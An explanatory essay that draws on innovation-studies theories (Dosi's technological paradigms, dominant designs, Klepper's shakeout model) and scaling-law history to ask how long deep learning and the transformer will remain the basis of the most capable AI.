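# Dominant designs, technological paradigms and lock-in as precedents for how long deep learning will last

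## What deep learning is, and what it would mean for it to last

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training many-layered neural networks with a procedure called gradient descent. It displaced older methods during the 2010s, and the leading AI systems of 2026 all rest on it. Researchers in innovation studies, a field with roots in economics, history and management, study why industries settle on one technology, how long that technology lasts and what replaces it. Most of their cases are physical technologies, such as engines, aircraft, ships and electronic components. Whether these cases can help anyone judge how long deep learning will remain the way to build the most capable AI is an open question, and much of the difficulty is in defining "remain".

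### How the machinery works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers representing the input, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, enter a first layer of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and sends the answer to the next layer. The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons. A large model can have trillions of them, and they are learned in training rather than written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training an image model may lead its first layers to detect edges and basic shapes, and its deeper layers to detect faces or objects.

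Gradient descent is how the weights get their values. The procedure measures how wrong the network's output is with a single number, the loss, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that number. (The method for finding these slopes, layer by layer from the output backwards, is backpropagation.) Then it moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

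new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

A toy network might have one weight, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 1.6, to 2.6. The output becomes 5.2 and the error falls to 0.64. A real training run adjusts all the weights at once in this way, and repeats the process over billions or trillions of examples.

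Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in such a run. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that it has grown about fourfold a year in the largest runs over the past decade, or roughly a millionfold in total. These runs use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that carry out many multiplications at once. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, or of Google's comparable chips, running for weeks or months.

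Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the loss measures the error of each prediction. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Gradient descent adjusts the network in both stages.

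The transformer, introduced in 2017, is an arrangement of neural network layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its distinctive part is attention. For each token, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance and mixes in information from those that score highly. This lets it connect a pronoun to a noun several sentences back. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the stored record of past tokens grows with the text (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). Some rival designs instead keep a running summary of fixed size, called a recurrent state. They need less computation and memory for long texts, but they can't look up individual earlier tokens.

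### Where AI stands in December 2026

Deep learning systems are the strongest AI systems in existence, and they are still improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes both as configurations of the company's most capable large language model (a large network pretrained mainly on text) to that date. Anthropic says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5.1 is better than the June release at coding and multi-step knowledge work. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft fixes, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language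 in under two weeks.

Forecasts and safety findings drawn from these systems apply to later ones only to the extent that they share the same design. For instance, a safety check that relies on reading a model's written reasoning steps won't work on a system that doesn't write any. Research habits may also be specific to the design. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the field's current preference for working results over theoretical understanding to deep learning in particular, and acknowledges that later paradigms may not share it.

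### Four things that could last

Someone who says that deep learning will last may have any of four claims in mind, and each can fail while the others hold.

The broadest claim is that the most capable systems will still consist mainly of layered networks trained by gradient descent, even if their architecture, training data and chips change. From here on, "deep learning lasts" means this unless the text names a narrower claim.

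A narrower claim is that the transformer will last. This seems nearly certain in the short run. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 19 forecasters gave a 98% chance that transformers would still lead most language tests on 1 January 2027, on a question that opened in May 2024. Examples are also easy to find. Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* model card describes one member of Google's Gemma 4 family as a single transformer that takes in text, images and sound.

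But the design has changed while the name has stayed the same. Tan and colleagues classified 58 releases of language models by how they handle context. Hybrids of different mechanisms made up none of the 6 releases from 2022–23, 9 of the 25 from 2024–25, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 (up to 22 September). The sample is hand-picked, and some of these hybrids only mix one kind of attention with another, so the trend overstates the move away from attention. Their list of eleven high-performing open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) is a better indication. Five combine attention with recurrent-state layers, at about three recurrent layers to every attention layer, and all eleven keep some means of looking up individual tokens. The makers of the leading closed models publish much less about their architecture, so it is hard to say how far those models have changed in the same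 way.

The current recipe is pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. The order of the stages has stayed the same, but their shares of compute have changed. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages, which often use artificial practice tasks, began to match and even exceed general pretraining in compute use. If developers started with reinforcement learning and stopped training models to predict human text, they would have abandoned this recipe but would still be using gradient training.

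The last claim is that AI will continue to run on GPUs and similar chips. Deep learning could outlast these chips if engineers moved trained networks onto analog or brain-inspired hardware. The chips could also outlast deep learning if a quite different method ran well on the GPUs that companies have already bought.

### What counts as a successor

Writers on AI disagree about how many paradigms the field has gone through, mostly because some define a paradigm more broadly than others. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) borrows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea that science alternates between normal work and revolutions, and counts four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence", the last resting on large pretrained models. By that count, deep learning had already given way to "general intelligence" by 2023. But Dhar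 names the pretrained deep neural network as the new paradigm's model solution, so anyone asking whether gradient training persists would see no break. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) treats the transformer as a new paradigm that emerged within deep learning, without a complete rupture.

Two other works try to define in advance what would count as a real break. Genewein and colleagues separate "evolutions" of the current approach from "paradigm shifts". They count longer memory and learning after release as evolutions, because a large community already works on them with frontier-scale models, and wholly new architectures or optimisation procedures as shifts. But this distinction partly measures popularity, so an idea could change category simply because more laboratories took it up.

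*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a higher bar for a new era. It classes state-space models, a family of recurrent-state designs, as evolution within the current lineage, along with brain-inspired and quantum computing in their present form. A new era would need at least one of four developments: reliable human-level ability across all cognitive domains, a learning method that replaces backpropagation, AI systems that redesign themselves into qualitatively better ones, or populations of AI systems that develop without human direction. Only replacing backpropagation would be a change of method. A gradient-trained transformer could in principle bring about any of the other three, so the world might be transformed while deep learning continues.

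The question of durability is simpler if we consider method alone. On that basis, a successor is a way of building the most capable AI systems that does not rely mainly on deep learning. A technique that beats neural networks only at scheduling trains would not qualify, because it is a rival in only one use. Replacing every transformer with a state-space model would not count either, because gradient descent also trains state-space models. Layered networks whose weights came from another learning rule would strictly count as a successor, but they would be closely related to deep learning, and many findings about layered networks would probably still apply.

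Hybrids need a rule of their own, and there are two sorts. Where all the parts are gradient-trained, as in the mixtures of attention and recurrent layers above, the system is deep learning without qualification. It also counts as a modified transformer for as long as attention layers do the looking-up of individual tokens. (That is generous to the transformer, given that three layers in four may be something else.)

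The harder cases are systems that combine a trained network with something else, such as a search procedure, a database or a program that checks proofs. A useful test is how much the system could still do without the network, or with a much weaker one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches through possible moves, but trained networks direct the search towards promising moves and evaluate the positions it reaches. It would lose most of its strength without them, so it counts as deep learning. The same is true of a system in which a language model writes mathematical proofs and a conventional program verifies them. But if the most capable AI in the world used hand-built or automatically discovered symbolic programs to plan and reason, and a neural network only to label camera images, it would be a successor to deep learning.

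Many cases will fall between these. Here, a hybrid counts as deep learning unless its other components clearly supply most of the capability. This rule makes deep learning look more durable, and a reader who prefers an even split would expect a successor somewhat earlier on the same facts. A method's origin doesn't matter, so a better approach that used no neural networks would be a successor even if language models invented it.

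### What makes a precedent informative

Almost any two technologies are alike in some respect, so historical comparisons with AI are easy to make and mostly worthless. A past case is informative about deep learning only when the mechanism that kept the old technology in place, or displaced it, also operates in AI. Testing this requires naming the mechanism, working out what conditions it needs, and checking whether those conditions hold in how people actually build, sell and use AI. The comparison should also include cases where the mechanism was present but the outcome went the other way, which are easy to overlook because histories of technology tend to focus on dramatic replacements.

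A comparison with mains electricity shows how this can go wrong. Alternating current has supplied homes for more than a century, and someone might expect deep learning to last similarly long because electricity and AI both serve a vast range of purposes, need enormous investment and spread through the whole economy.

But alternating current lasted largely because of compatibility, not because it was useful for many things. Power stations, lines and household appliances have to match in voltage and frequency, so no household can change the standard alone, and a utility that changed it overnight would ruin its customers' equipment. Most users of a language model just send text and get text back. The supplier could switch to another kind of system, and as long as the answers were at least as good, customers would have nothing to replace. The long life of alternating current is therefore no evidence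 that these customers will be tied to deep learning. There may be compatibility pressure elsewhere in AI, for example between chips and the software written for them, but that has to be shown with evidence about chips and software rather than by analogy with electricity.

By the same standard, a case that looks nothing like AI can be a good precedent. Aircraft engines, for example, are worth studying if their engineers faced the same kind of choice as AI researchers, between refining a design that worked and betting on one that did not work yet.

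We also need to check whether AI has mechanisms that the older cases lacked. Petrol engines did not help researchers develop batteries, but present AI systems already speed up some AI research, for example by writing code. Genewein and colleagues expect that even systems short of human-level ability may help to find new paradigms. They also note that this kind of feedback has no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. If this feedback grows strong, the time an industry once needed to find and develop a replacement will be a poor guide to the time AI will need, even where the historical mechanism matches in every other way.

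## Technological paradigms and trajectories

Deep learning might last partly because of how engineers think. People who share training, tools and past successes tend to look for the next improvement close to the last one. The economist Giovanni Dosi built a theory of technical change on this tendency, and the standard starting point is Dosi (1982), *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*.

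Before Dosi, economists mostly held either that inventors respond to what buyers want or that scientific discoveries turn into products more or less automatically. As Pedota, Grilli and Piscitello point out in *Technological paradigms and the power of convergence*, the first view has trouble explaining sudden breaks in technology, because buyers' wants rarely change that abruptly, and the second tends to overlook economic conditions. Dosi argued that science, markets and institutions together select one way of solving a problem, which then gains a momentum of its own.

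### Dosi's account

Dosi, like Dhar, took the word "paradigm" from Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, scientists between revolutions solve puzzles whose acceptable solutions they can already roughly picture, and Dosi thought engineers work in much the same way. He also drew on the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who wrote in 1977 about technological "regimes" and "natural trajectories". Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, acknowledge that the notions of paradigm and regime overlap a good deal.

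Peine (2006), in *Technological Paradigms Revisited*, quotes Dosi's definition of a technological paradigm as a "'model' or 'pattern' of solution of selected technological problems", based on selected principles from natural science and selected material technologies. Each selection excludes alternatives. In deep learning, researchers select problems for which they can collect many examples and compute a score. Their principles come from calculus and statistics, and their materials are GPUs and very large datasets.

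A technological trajectory is the path of improvement that engineers follow within one paradigm. Dosi and Nelson describe two in aviation, one civil and one military. In both, designers steadily improved the trade-offs between engine power, take-off weight, cruising speed, wing loading and range. The designs stayed within a narrow band, which Dosi and Nelson attribute to what engineers knew how to do. If engineers could have recombined techniques freely, customers' different needs and budgets would have led to increasingly varied aircraft.

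Cimoli and Dosi (1994), in *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning And Development*, infer from this that the direction of improvement should stay much the same even where prices differ. AI offers a rough test. US export controls have kept Chinese developers from buying the most powerful chips, so computation is scarcer for them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek responded by building transformers that need less computation per token rather than turning to a different kind of AI. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that no one had a better alternative.

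The same habits that guide engineers can also blind them to alternatives, which Dosi called the exclusion effect. Part of the reason is that learning is local and cumulative, as Cimoli and Dosi put it. Someone who has trained neural networks for ten years knows many tricks for keeping a training run stable, but almost none of them would help with a system of logical rules. In *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?*, Martinelli cites the aviation historian Walter Vincenti, who compared the engineer to a blind person feeling their way down an unfamiliar passage with a cane. The cane and the walls stand for heuristics, or rules of thumb, which make the search orderly but keep it within one passage.

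Shared standards of performance have a similar effect. AI researchers often compare language models by their loss at predicting text. A program that reasons with logical rules may have no such loss, so it can look like a failure by a measure it wasn't designed for.

According to Dosi, new paradigms arise when a scientific breakthrough opens a new route or when engineers can no longer advance along the old one. Economic, social and institutional pressures then narrow the candidates, and buyers choose among those that remain. Pedota and colleagues add convergence, in which existing technologies improve separately until they become useful in combination. Their example is 3D printing, which drew on computer-aided design and manufacturing and new ways of depositing material.

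Deep learning's own rise looks a lot like convergence. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) date many of deep learning's key ideas to the 1950s and 1980s, and note that researchers could apply them at scale only when suitable chips, software and data became available in the 2010s. The ideas behind a successor could therefore already be in print without looking promising.

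### Where the comparison with Kuhn is weak

Peine distinguishes two things Kuhn meant by "paradigm". One is the set of theories, rules and values that a scientific community shares. The other is the exemplar, a concrete solved problem that other researchers imitate. Kuhn considered exemplars the new part of his work. Peine argues that innovation researchers adopted Kuhn's ideas of shared beliefs and revolutions but made little use of exemplars, though Dosi came closest by counting working devices as part of a paradigm.

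The neglect matters for deep learning because an example, more than a theory, spread through the field in the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a large image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Researchers in other areas copied its approach well before anyone could explain its success.

Dosi's definition also assumes that technologies rest on principles from natural science. Peine objects that engineers often develop technologies with little reference to such principles. Dosi conceded that the similarity between science and technology might be tenuous, according to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of the 1982 paper.

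Scientists mostly judge one another's work, whereas engineers also have to satisfy customers. A customer can run two AI systems on the same task and switch to the better one without changing their mind about how AI ought to work. If a successor to deep learning did better on tasks that people pay for, it could therefore take over faster than a new scientific theory usually does, even if most deep learning researchers disliked it.

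### Scaling as a trajectory

The clearest trajectory in deep learning is scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the loss of many language models of different sizes. They found that, when developers divide compute well between the size of the model and the length of training, loss falls as a power of compute:

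loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. By the estimate from Genewein and colleagues given earlier, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by about that much over the past decade. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict, and it can fall by much more than 11% on the few that require knowledge or reasoning.

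Older technologies have similar curves. *Technology and the Economy* (Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini, 2002) gives Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as the most famous example of a trajectory. Dosi and Nelson also discuss the engineer Theodore Wright's 1936 rule, based on aircraft manufacturing data, that unit cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced so far.

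Wright's rule has the same mathematical form as the scaling law, but the two describe different processes. Aircraft makers moved down Wright's curve by building more aircraft and learning from the experience. The scaling law relates the compute used in a single training run to the result of that run. A laboratory can fit the curve to small models and estimate what a large one will achieve before paying to train it. Few earlier industries could predict the next step along their trajectory so precisely.

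The 2020 law is now history as practical guidance. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher, which had used about the same compute. Their formula has three terms:

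loss = E + A / (number of weights)^0.34 + B / (number of tokens)^0.28

A and B are constants fitted to the data. E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute if the developer divides the compute optimally.

Developers have also moved on from the 2022 advice. It minimises loss for a given training budget, but a company that serves millions of users also pays for every answer, and smaller models cost less to run. In 2024 Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 90 times as much text per weight as Chinchilla had.

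Researchers have also extended scaling beyond pretraining. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it published results showing that accuracy on a mathematics examination rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. This held both for compute used in reinforcement learning and for compute used at answer time, when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before replying. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that S-shaped curves fitted the gains from reinforcement learning better than power laws did. On such a curve, performance approaches a ceiling, whose height depends partly on the training method.

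### New trajectories or a new paradigm?

Many people in AI called these changes a new paradigm. The size of the improvement doesn't show whether they were right, because Dosi and Nelson count any advance along an existing trajectory as "normal" progress, however large or fast, and reserve "radical innovation" for changes of paradigm.

Martinelli looked for changes in what engineers knew and how they searched for solutions across seven generations of telephone exchange switches. From a sample of 6,214 patents covering 1924 to 2003, she traced the main chain of citations from earlier inventions to later ones, then read the patents along it to see which problems engineers were tackling and how. Some heuristics persisted from one generation to the next, so a new generation did not necessarily mean a new paradigm. She dated the emergence of a new paradigm to the mid-1990s.

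By that test, reinforcement learning and answer-time computation are new trajectories within deep learning. Developers still train layered networks by gradient descent on the same kinds of chip, and they still find something they can score and use compute to raise the score. They have moved from scoring how well models predict text to scoring how well they complete tasks, and tasks with checkable answers have become a scarce input alongside text.

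Dosi and Nelson observe that a new paradigm usually brings new dimensions of performance. When solid-state components replaced valves, for instance, engineers cared less about heat loss and far more about miniaturisation. But the new components also worked on a different physical principle, and nothing comparable has happened in AI. Still, someone who defines a paradigm by its measures of success could reasonably call reinforcement learning a new one, without implying that deep learning had ended.

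*The Transformer Paradigm* places the break earlier, in how the transformer processes its input. An ordinary layer's weights stay fixed once training ends, but in attention the network computes numbers from the current text and uses them like weights to transform its representations of the tokens. The paper illustrates this with a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and decide which is which. When GPT-4.5 had a 187-word prompt describing a personality and style, judges took it for the human in 72.8% of 254 tests, compared with 35.5% of 141 tests when it had a 21-word prompt.

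The result shows how much a prompt can matter, but it is weak evidence for a new principle, since any system that uses its instructions well should do better with fuller ones. The paper presents the result as an illustration, not a test, and acknowledges that earlier networks also generated weights as they ran. Even if the transformer did introduce a new principle of inference, developers still find its trained weights by gradient descent.

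Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, use the word on a much larger scale. They ask whether AI as a whole is starting a technological revolution, and their evidence is a worldwide set of AI patents from 2000 to 2016. Over that period patenting accelerated and spread from the core information technology industries into other services, while young and small applicants gained ground. They conclude that AI may bring a new paradigm or, at least, a radical transformation within the existing one of information and communication technology. (The abstract of their working paper, *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* (2024), mentions only the first possibility.)

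Their data end the year before the transformer appeared. More importantly, they ask about AI's place in the economy, which is closer to what the economist Carlota Perez calls a "techno-economic paradigm", a whole group of related technologies. AI could become such a paradigm and remain one even if the way people build it changes completely several times.

### Has AI research narrowed?

If Dosi is right about the exclusion effect, AI research should have become more concentrated as deep learning succeeded. Klinger and colleagues tried to measure this. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before formal publication, and used subject categories and vocabulary to identify those on AI. They then used a statistical model to group the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and discarded 193 that were too generic or too hard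 to interpret.

They used three kinds of diversity measure. Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics, where two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. It doesn't depend on how popular each topic is. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two by multiplying the distance between each pair of topics by both topics' shares of the papers, then adding up the results. Suppose a field has two topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half the papers, the Rao–Stirling score is 0.5 (counting the pair in both orders). If the split is 90 to 10, the score drops to 0.18, while the Weitzman measure stays the same.

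Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure levelled off earlier in most versions. Some robustness checks showed a decline at the end, but the main result is that diversity stopped growing, which is milder than the paper's title suggests.

In random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, companies had narrower portfolios than other institutions on every measure. Papers with a company author also received more citations on average (26.5 against 13.6), so companies may influence the field more than their share of papers would suggest. The comparison between individual organisations is less convincing. Across 188 of them, companies were narrower in all twelve estimates using balance or Rao–Stirling, but only three estimates were clearly distinguishable from zero.

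The largest problem is that diversity is measured by topic rather than by method. If researchers in medicine, robotics and security all adopt neural networks, AI research covers more topics with a narrower range of methods. That may partly explain why diversity rose just as deep learning was taking off. Topics linked to symbolic methods declined relative to others, and companies specialised in areas such as reinforcement learning and software for GPUs, which is more direct evidence of narrowing. Even so, the field grew so fast, with 60% of the AI papers in the collection appearing after 2018, that a topic could lose share while gaining researchers.

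The data also stop more than two years before the boom in chatbots. Tan and colleagues' count of model designs, described earlier, runs to September 2026 and shows growing variety, all of it within deep learning. One would expect this if researchers were exploring the paradigm thoroughly, and the count can't measure how many people are working outside it.

### What the theory can predict

Dosi's theory is most useful for predicting where people will search. It predicts that AI companies will look for their next gains in new layer designs, better data, further training stages and different ways of using compute, because their knowledge and equipment give them an advantage there. The turn to reinforcement learning and answer-time computation fits this prediction well. It would be strong evidence against the theory if leading laboratories moved much of their spending to methods without gradient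 training while their existing methods were still improving quickly.

The theory offers no way to predict when a paradigm will end. The STEPS Centre notes that Dosi offered no model for predicting a particular paradigm, and Dosi and Nelson warn that even a well-established trajectory gives no unbiased estimate of how long the next advance will take or what it will cost. A scientific breakthrough could come while the old technology is still improving smoothly. Even if engineers could recognise a blocked trajectory in time, it would not reliably signal the end of the paradigm, because they may find another trajectory within the same paradigm, as AI developers did when they began to scale reinforcement learning.

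A paradigm's long success is also harder to interpret when most research is concentrated on it. Deep learning may have lasted because no better method exists, or because few people have had the money and computing power to look for one.

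## Dominant designs

Dosi was interested in where engineers look for improvements. William Abernathy and James Utterback, who studied American manufacturing in the 1970s, looked at what happens once rival versions of a new product reach the market. They thought that one version usually wins and becomes the dominant design, the form that most of an industry adopts and then refines. Later researchers gave the idea a numerical threshold, which can be used to check whether deep learning or the transformer qualifies.

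### From many designs to one

Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes three phases in an industry's development. In the fluid phase, nobody knows what buyers will want or which technical approach will work, so firms try very different designs and make them in small numbers with general-purpose tools. In the transitional phase, some designs sell well enough to justify standardising production. Once a dominant design emerges, the industry enters the specific phase. Products become alike, and firms compete on price, working mostly on making the same product more cheaply with specialised equipment. Changing the product becomes expensive because the factory has to change too.

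Between 1905 and 1909, Ford sold five different engines, with two to six cylinders, built by craftsmen in a flexible workshop. Then it settled on the Model T, and within 15 years it was making 2 million engines of that design a year. The light bulb is a similar case. The main inventions were in place by 1909, and over the next 46 years small changes cut the price of a 60-watt bulb from $1.60 to $0.20 and the labour needed to make one from 3 minutes to about 11 seconds.

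A dominant design doesn't have to be the best at any one thing. The DC-3 airliner of the 1930s was the most economical large, fast plane that could fly long distances, though it was not the largest, fastest or longest-range aircraft of its time. Manufacturers made no major change to commercial aircraft from 1936 until the jets of the 1950s, though their refinements halved the operating cost per passenger-mile.

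Utterback also expects the number of firms to peak at about the time the dominant design appears, and then to fall sharply in a shakeout. The American car industry peaked at 75 firms in 1923, the year Dodge introduced the all-steel closed body. Within two years 23 of them had left or merged, and by 1926 closed steel bodies made up 80% of production. But Utterback had already named the Model T as the dominant design, and it came 14 years before the peak. This weakens the car industry's support for his prediction, because a historian who can choose between two dominant designs is quite likely to find one whose date fits.

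### A cycle of breakthroughs

In 1990 the management researchers Anderson and Tushman turned the model into a cycle. The cycle starts with a discontinuity, an innovation that breaks with the established design. An era of ferment follows, in which many variants compete. Then a dominant design emerges and firms improve it in small steps, possibly until another discontinuity restarts the cycle.

Anderson and Tushman tested this on the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982). They counted a design as dominant if a single configuration, or a narrow range of configurations, accounted for over 50% of new product sales or new process installations and kept a 50% share for at least four years (quoted in Murmann and Frenken, 2006, *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*).

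Anderson and Tushman found that, where patents did not interfere, a single dominant design generally followed each discontinuity. The first version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design, and dominant designs lagged behind the best performance available in the industry. Sales always peaked after the dominant design emerged. Most of the technical progress they observed came during the eras of ferment.

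Some of this fits AI well. AlexNet started the rush to deep learning in 2012, but developers soon replaced its arrangement of layers. The transformer of 2017 was a translation system with two halves, one to read the original sentence and one to write the translation, and most of today's language models descend from the writing half alone. But the fit depends on how the design is defined. If it is defined as attention alone, one could say that the first version did become the standard.

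The finding that progress slows once a dominant design emerges fits AI less well. If the transformer has been the dominant design since about 2020, AI has improved enormously during what should have been the slow part of the cycle. Either AI is an exception, or the ferment over how to build and train these models isn't over.

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, Anderson and Tushman also distinguished breakthroughs that build on firms' existing skills from breakthroughs that make those skills obsolete. They predicted that ferment would last longer after the second kind, and that newcomers would then set the standard. Their results confirmed that the length of ferment and who sets the standard both depend on how the breakthrough affects existing skills. A successor to deep learning would probably make much of AI developers' experience less valuable. On this account, several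 versions of the successor might compete for some time, and deep learning could continue to sell well during that period.

### Why one design wins

Murmann and Frenken reviewed the empirical studies and found five explanations for why a particular design wins.

Abernathy and Utterback argue that a design becomes dominant because it offers the best compromise between the things buyers care about, so rivals must copy it or lose customers. The transformer is a plausible example. Unlike the recurrent networks it displaced, it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits GPUs. In return, developers accept that it needs a lot of computation for long texts.

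Other researchers attribute dominant designs to economies of scale. If unit costs fall as output rises, a design that gets ahead early can sell for less than the others even if it is no better. Network externalities have a similar effect, because a product such as a fax machine is more useful to each buyer when more people own compatible ones. In either case, chance may decide which design gets the early lead.

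Firms can also act deliberately to make their own design dominant. JVC licensed its VHS video format to many other manufacturers and beat Sony's Betamax, although Sony had reached the market first. Finally, products such as nuclear power stations and flight simulators are so complex and expensive to develop that the organisations with a stake in them often negotiate the design among themselves, and market competition has less influence.

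These explanations imply different lifespans for a design. If the transformer won because it was the best compromise, it is safe only until somebody finds a better one. If it won through scale or compatibility, it could survive a better rival, at least for a while. Its market share would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the threshold alone which explanation applies to AI.

### Klepper's objection

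The economist Steven Klepper thought that industries could shrink to a few firms without any design becoming dominant. In *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, Klepper (1996) built a model in which firms differ in their ability to innovate, and large firms gain more from each innovation because they can apply it to more units. For example, an improvement that saves $1 per car is worth $10,000 a year to a firm that makes 10,000 cars a year, and $1 million to one that makes a million. The larger firm can therefore afford more research, which lowers its costs and helps it grow further. Prices fall until newcomers can no longer enter profitably, and weaker firms leave.

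Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared the competing theories with the histories of the American car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. They concluded that innovation had helped some early entrants build a growing lead, and that neither dominant designs nor any particular innovation had triggered the shakeouts.

According to AcaWiki's summary of Klepper and Simons's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, product innovation in cars and tyres began to decline at about the start of the shakeout while process innovation rose, roughly as Abernathy and Utterback would expect. But in televisions and penicillin, product innovation increased after the shakeout began. Penicillin may fall outside Abernathy and Utterback's model because it isn't an assembled product, but televisions are the sort of product the model is supposed to cover.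 Klepper and Simons acknowledged that no theory, including Klepper's, fitted all the evidence.

Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson, in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, also dispute the timing. They argue that firms often start leaving an industry in large numbers long before a dominant design emerges, and that a key cause is a single product with unexpectedly high demand.

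Only a few companies can afford to train leading AI models, but this is poor evidence that the design has settled. Klepper's mechanism would produce the same concentration while the design was still open, because a company with many customers can spread the cost of research and training over all of them. In the four industries that Klepper and Simons studied, the leading firms also dominated product innovation. Today's AI companies might likewise keep their position by developing deep learning's successor themselves.

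### Does AI pass the threshold?

Applying Anderson and Tushman's rule means counting sales within a class of product, and the result depends heavily on which class is chosen. In commercial language models, deep learning has had nearly the whole market since OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. That satisfies the rule, with more than 50% of the market for more than four years, but almost by definition, because a large language model is a neural network.

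Translation is a fairer test, since an older method once held that market. In 2016, Google began replacing its statistical system, which pieced together translations of short phrases, with a neural network. The other large services did the same, and none has gone back. Deep learning passes the test in translation, in speech and image recognition, and, by a wide margin, among the most capable general systems. It doesn't clearly pass for every kind of software people call AI. Banks, for example, still often use methods based on decision trees to predict who will repay a loan.

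The transformer is harder to test because companies report revenue but not architecture. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describe both as transformers, but neither shows how far the companies' newest models have changed. The best substitute is a count of releases. The figures below come from the survey by Tan and colleagues described earlier.

| What counts as the design | What the count covers | Share |
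|---|---|---|
| Any deep learning | 58 language model releases, 2022–2026 | 58 of 58 |
| A transformer in the broad sense, which can still look up individual tokens | 11 high-performing open-weight models | 11 of 11 |
| A transformer with no recurrent-state layers | The same 11 models | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| A model with one way of handling context throughout | 27 releases from 2026 | 10 of 27 (37%) |

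Deep learning easily passes the test for a dominant design. The transformer, broadly defined, has very probably passed too, although a list of eleven current models can't establish a four-year run. Under the strictest definition, single-mechanism models had the majority up to the end of 2025 and lost it in 2026. The 55% and 37% figures are rough because these counts give an obscure release the same weight as a model with hundreds of millions of users.

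The same thing happens with cars. Murmann and Frenken note that Abernathy identified the petrol engine as dominant from 1902 and one form of it, the V-8, as dominant in the 1930s. Both judgments can be right, because they answer questions at different levels of detail. (Which of a product's parts can be swapped easily, and which are core components that hold the rest in place, is a further question.)

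Even if deep learning clearly met the threshold, this would be weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because the threshold measures sales, while the claim that deep learning will last is about which systems are most capable. Dominant designs in the 1990 study lagged behind the technical frontier, so deep learning could keep most of the market for years after something else had overtaken it in ability. The successor would also be identified late, because it would first need four years with a majority of sales. Anderson and Tushman accepted that one can identify a dominant design only in retrospect.

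### Once, or again and again?

Researchers disagree about whether dominant designs get overthrown. In Abernathy and Utterback's original version, as Murmann and Frenken describe it, a dominant design emerges once in a product's life. Fernando Suarez and Utterback later examined seven types of product and found that in each the dominant design lasted as long as the product had buyers. Anderson and Tushman, by contrast, expected a new dominant design after each technological discontinuity.

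Much of this disagreement comes from how people define the product. Utterback describes how machine-made ice replaced ice cut from lakes, and how the mechanical refrigerator then replaced machine-made ice. If the product is natural ice, the established way of harvesting it lasted as long as the natural ice trade did, but if the product is a means of keeping food cold, the industry changed technology twice and the ice companies led neither change.

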